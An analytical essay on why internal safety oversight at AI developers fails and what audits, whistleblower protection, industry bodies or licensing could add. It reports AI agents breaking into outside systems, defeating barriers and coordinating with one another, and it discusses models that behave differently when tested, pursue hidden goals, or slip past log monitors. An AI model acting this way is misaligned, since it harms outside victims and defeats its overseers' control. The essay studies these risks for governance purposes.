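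Meta's internal reviewers apparently approved unacceptable rules for its chatbots, so nobody needed to bypass the review. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal rulebook that allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had Meta's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

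xAI has admitted a bypass in the strict sense. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission and had circumvented the review that such changes required. It promised new checks so that employees could not do this again. In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours. The promised checks had either missed this update or did not apply to it.

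Musk presented himself at the trial as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But when OpenAI's lawyers questioned his own witness, Campbell, she said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. As far as her testimony shows, she had never worked on xAI's controls, so her opinion is better evidence of the two companies' reputations than of their practices.

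Models at two other developers have also broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic published an investigation of three such incidents on 30 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta's case became public through press reports in early August. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to mistakes in setting up the test environment. It considers what happened at OpenAI more serious, because the agents there defeated the barriers themselves and coordinated with one another.

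### How cases become public

Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, but its controls are not necessarily the weakest, because more is publicly known about them. Musk's lawyers questioned its executives in court but had no reason to ask the same questions about xAI. OpenAI's public agreement with California's attorney general also sets out its safety committee's powers, so outsiders can ask whether the committee has used them.

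| Case | Best evidence | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter's two delays | Sworn testimony | Musk's lawsuit |
| Murati and the exemption | Sworn testimony | Musk's lawsuit |
| GPT-4 in India | Sworn testimony and press interviews | User complaints, then journalists |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's report | The victim announced the attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Company statement | OpenAI and the press |
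| Anthropic's risk report | METR's review | Anthropic gave METR access |
| Missing risk tiers | OpenAI's own documents | A watchdog compared them |
| Grok's changed instructions | Company statement | Users saw the results |

Several of these failures became public because they affected someone outside the company. Successful controls are also easy to miss, as in the drug industry. Kolter's committee had delayed two models, but this was confirmed under oath only because of a competitor's lawsuit.

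Companies can also control when they disclose safety incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did. Still, outsiders have often had to discover incidents themselves. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an article by advocates for whistleblowers, lists later reports of OpenAI agents interfering with a German wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. According to the article, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

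A company's early account of an incident can therefore be misleading even when the company is not hiding anything. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords or keys. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. The two statements may not count the same kinds of event. Some of the increase also probably came from more thorough searching, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have had fewer incidents to report.

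## What would have to be added before internal oversight in AI could be relied on?

Reviewers at drug and nuclear companies have outside support. Outsiders have settled how to measure the main harms, the law specifies when companies need permission to proceed, and inspectors can check the facts behind a decision. AI developers have much less of this support, so a review board copied from a drug company would be weaker inside an AI company, even if its members were just as good.

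| | Drugs | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reviewers measure harm | Deaths and injuries, compared between groups of patients | Radiation doses, leak rates and accident risks, many with legal limits | Tests of what a model can do, with thresholds that each company sets |
| When a company needs permission | Before the first patient, and again before sale | Before operating, and before certain changes | No general requirement in American or EU law |
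| What outsiders can see | Factories, trial records and committee minutes | The whole site, with resident inspectors in the United States | Mostly what the company chooses to show, plus the reports that California and the EU require |

### What AI lacks

Reviewers at an AI developer usually have to judge a harm that has not happened yet, whereas the torcetrapib committee could count deaths in two groups of patients. Schuett gives several reasons why the reviewers' tests can mislead them. The company may not test for the right capability, laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

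*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which fall into official hazard categories, each with required safeguards. It proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories publish a similar scale for AI within six months. A common scale would stop a company from setting a threshold just above its newest model. But reviewers would still need a way to tell which level a model had reached, and Anthropic said in February that tests could no longer show this clearly.

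AI also has no fixed point at which a company must get permission to proceed, and requiring it at public release may be too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use their strongest models internally first. A model that can do AI research speeds up work on its successor, so the leading company may pull further ahead of its competitors by not sharing it, and some models may never be released. If a model doing this research secretly pursued goals its developers had not intended, it could influence the next model before any release review began.

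Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of this internal use "appears absent". California has since begun to require summaries of the risks, but the Hugging Face attack still involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set up a board and a technical team to supervise internal use, and limit which staff may use the strongest models. They also recommend that the company describe each model's capabilities and safeguards to selected government agencies before staff begin using it. The first review would then come at roughly the same point as in drug regulation, before anyone is exposed to the risk.

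The other weakness is outsiders' limited access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. OpenAI, for example, asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

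### Where AI may be easier to oversee

An AI developer can record every command that an AI agent issues and use software to read all the records, whereas government inspectors can check only a small sample of the work at a nuclear plant. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of continuous auditing, which can reveal a problem almost immediately and does not require staff to stop work to gather documents. An auditor can also rerun a test on an exact copy of a model thousands of times, whereas repeating the torcetrapib trial would have endangered more patients.

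Even complete logs require judgement. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Software that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, will send staff about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them real. After a few weeks, staff may assume that the next alert is false too. Gomez and colleagues add that the records contain secrets worth stealing, and that someone has to check the auditing software itself. The company also has to switch its tools on, which OpenAI had not done before the Hugging Face attack.

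### Internal audit

Of the proposed additions, an internal audit team that reports to the board gives outsiders the least power. No frontier developer seemed to have such a team when Schuett argued for one. The White House accord now commits its signatories to an internal team that checks their controls, but it doesn't specify how the team should be designed. Gomez and colleagues describe the main design choices.

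| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions | Findings about a model go out of date fastest; findings about decision-making last longer but can miss technical failures |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or both | Employees can handle secrets more safely; outsiders look more independent |
| Frequency | Yearly, several times a year, after an unexpected event, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up safety staff's time |
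| Access | Policies, procedures, interviews and incident records, or logs and the model itself | Better evidence requires access to more sensitive material |

They favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The mix of in-house and outside auditors can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had a largely in-house one by 2024.

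Yearly audits, the norm for high-risk areas in other industries, may be too slow for AI models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, which is up to about half the time between releases.

Giving auditors access to a company's systems as well as its documents probably matters most. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for security incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its systems. Auditors who read only the documents could have missed this, just as the auditors at Davis-Besse missed the acid on the reactor lid.

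Internal audit makes a bypass more likely to be discovered, but it also causes delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. The best objection is that auditors can only inform a board, which may do nothing, as Ranbaxy's did. Schuett does not think voluntary audit is enough and expects regulation to be necessary eventually, perhaps including a duty to have an audit team.

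### Protection from removal

Caputo would give safety officials some of the protections that the US Federal Reserve has. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds itself from interest on its securities. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be for the board to ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and for the group's members to be protected against removal. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for the group's work.

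This would make the reviewers less dependent on management and harder to punish for objecting. But much would depend on who decides what counts as a good reason. OpenAI said it had a good reason to dismiss the three safety researchers in October, so the rule would have helped them only if somebody outside management had judged the case. Management could also keep the reviewers but take away their duties, so a company would have to protect those duties as well as the reviewers' employment.

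Caputo accepts that protected officials would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. An official with poor judgement would also be hard to remove. For similar reasons, American courts have become less willing to accept agencies that the president cannot control. Caputo replies that a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public interest. Caputo thinks some outside regulation would be necessary even with these protections.

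### Evaluators with an employee's access

Brundage and colleagues propose that companies throughout the industry give outside auditors the kind of access Altman promised in September. Auditors could examine a model's inner workings, its training records and the company's safety decisions, and could interview staff. Their audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the company changed something important that those conclusions depended on.

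The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a well-run audit today therefore cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important.

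Access like this makes a bypass easier to detect and prevents the team under review from choosing all the evidence. It also creates a security risk, because an evaluator's account could become a way to steal the model. Companies can reduce this risk by restricting access. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read two models' private reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate.

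The strongest objection is that auditors whom the company chooses and pays may be too lenient, as they were in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. They would also look urgently for other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

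Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify, and the information was sensitive. The paper recommends that officials carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public supervision. The comparison describes what governments do but does not measure which arrangement works best.

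Some AI companies now support outside audits of their own models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed such a law. Senator Adam Schiff wants a legal requirement for independent monitors inside every AI company. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress made a mistake by letting social media companies regulate themselves. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and allies including Consumer Reports wrote in a September letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

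### Protection for whistleblowers

Even evaluators with good access may need an employee to tell them where to look. Schuett suggests that employees could report concerns to internal audit. If an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who delays its release, the engineer could tell the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can go straight to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer can also show them material that would be dangerous to publish.

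This does not help if the board agrees with the research lead, so employees also need a safe way to reach someone outside. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes a campaign by current and former AI staff for a "right to warn" boards, regulators and the public. The campaign arose partly because departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares, potentially worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised, said it had never enforced the provision, and promised to remove it.

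Whistleblower protection counters reprisals and makes it harder for a company to hide that it bypassed internal oversight. It costs little compared with a permanent team of inspectors, although companies reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Letting employees report to a regulator with security clearance would reduce that risk. The main objection is that reports often come late, as Thakur's did at Ranbaxy, and a dangerous model could spread much faster than a generic drug. Employees of AI companies also stand to gain less money than Thakur did, unless their company has defrauded the government.

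### An industry body under government supervision

One company's reviewers may hesitate to delay a model when they expect competitors to release theirs. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a law student writing in Lawfare, proposes binding all the leading developers to the same rules. The proposal is based on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, all of which must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them, and most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

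For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require large developers to join an industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. A company that skipped them could be fined or have its model suspended, and the agency could go to court if the industry body did nothing.

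Thomas argues that this would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, including when care delays a release. It would also make it harder for one company to loosen a rule just before a release. Companies would fund the body through fees, so it could offer salaries that a government agency cannot. But Thomas would let minor rule changes, including updates to tests, take effect immediately, with the agency able to suspend them afterwards. Even a small change to a test can decide whether a model passes, so the agency would need to approve any change that makes a test easier to pass before it takes effect.

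Capture by the industry is the most serious objection. ARI's letter says that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. An AI body might have only a dozen members, all of them powerful. FINRA also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. A dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000. INPO's experience with Peach Bottom suggests that the supervising agency would have to be willing to step in when members were too polite to one another.

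### Approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Companies would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it. Hinton said in October that convincing a regulator a drug is safe costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least the same requirement, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

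Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, supports the idea with the history of thalidomide. In 1960, when the drug was already on sale in dozens of countries, Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application to sell it in the United States. She refused it because the company had not provided enough evidence of safety, and she held to that decision although the company's representatives visited dozens of times and some FDA colleagues criticised her. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. Kelsey was under pressure, but her employer did not stand to profit from the drug.

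If a company needs a regulator's approval to release a model, it gains much less by skipping its own internal review. The requirement would also have to cover internal use, or a company could avoid it by keeping its strongest models private. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that approach this differently.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the government could do |
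|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse a licence, without which a company could not release a model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use or release | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

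The SAFE AI Act is the only one with supporters from both parties. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, and about five major models could appear in that time at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a developer almost immediately. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also favours federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

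The Trump administration has rejected a formal licensing system, which its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out in July (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In practice, its approach may differ less from licensing than this suggests. Also in July, the administration was close to finishing a voluntary system for evaluating models before release, and Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was really voluntary. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

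The hardest question for any approval system is what the developer would have to prove. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular illness by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. People use a general-purpose model for so many tasks that no trial could cover them all. A regulator could set narrower conditions, such as showing that safeguards stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon. It could also require companies to report harm after release, as Javorsky proposes. But a model that met these conditions could still be dangerous in ways nobody had thought to test.

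### The case against heavier regulation

Few people understand frontier models, and AI developers can pay them far more than governments can. Thomas also points to rigid government rules on hiring and management. Officials who cannot judge a company's evidence may approve everything, which gives the public false confidence, or delay everything to protect themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff for AI audits.

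The rules may soon be out of date. Thomas notes that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4. An agency that writes a test into law might force every company to keep running it after it is outdated.

Regulation can also protect the largest companies from competition. Javorsky supports an FDA for AI but concedes that the cost of drug approval shuts out many smaller firms, which then depend on large ones to invest in them or buy them. The large firms are also the ones that can afford to lobby the regulator. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, wanted to limit oversight to the largest developers and avoid "undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

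Caution can also do harm. The public blames a regulator who approves a dangerous drug, but seldom notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold. Javorsky thinks regulators' declining tolerance for risk is a key reason.

Nuclear power may be an even stronger warning against excessive regulation. Javorsky argues that regulators responded to accidents such as Chernobyl with overly strict rules, which helped limit the use of an energy source that causes about 600 times fewer deaths than oil per unit of electricity. If so, rules meant to save lives left people relying on more dangerous fuels. An overcautious AI regulator could similarly delay a model that would have helped researchers find a cure for a disease.

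### The replies

Supporters of regulation have good answers to some of these objections. Industry fees could pay for competitive salaries, and there are only a few frontier developers to supervise. Governments have built large expert staffs in nuclear safety and medicine. An agency could update its tests quickly if Congress let it use something like FINRA's faster procedure. Exempting small developers would limit the burden on them, and Thomas argues that compliance costs would hardly deter new competitors when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train.

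The evidence from drugs and nuclear power is also less clear than critics suggest. Drug research may have become more expensive partly because scientists made the easier discoveries first. Javorsky notes that the United States still accounted for nearly 59 per cent of the global biotech industry's value in 2021, though this does not show that the FDA caused the success. Nuclear power's good safety record comes largely from plants under strict regulation, so we cannot infer from it how safe lightly regulated plants would have been. Unlike a batch of pills, an AI model cannot be recalled once other people have copied it.

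How much delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a two-month review costs a developer and its customers $500 million and might prevent an accident that would cost $100 billion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point. Drug regulators can often estimate an effect that small by enrolling more patients. Nobody can yet estimate it for a new AI model, so supporters and opponents of approval both rely heavily on judgement.
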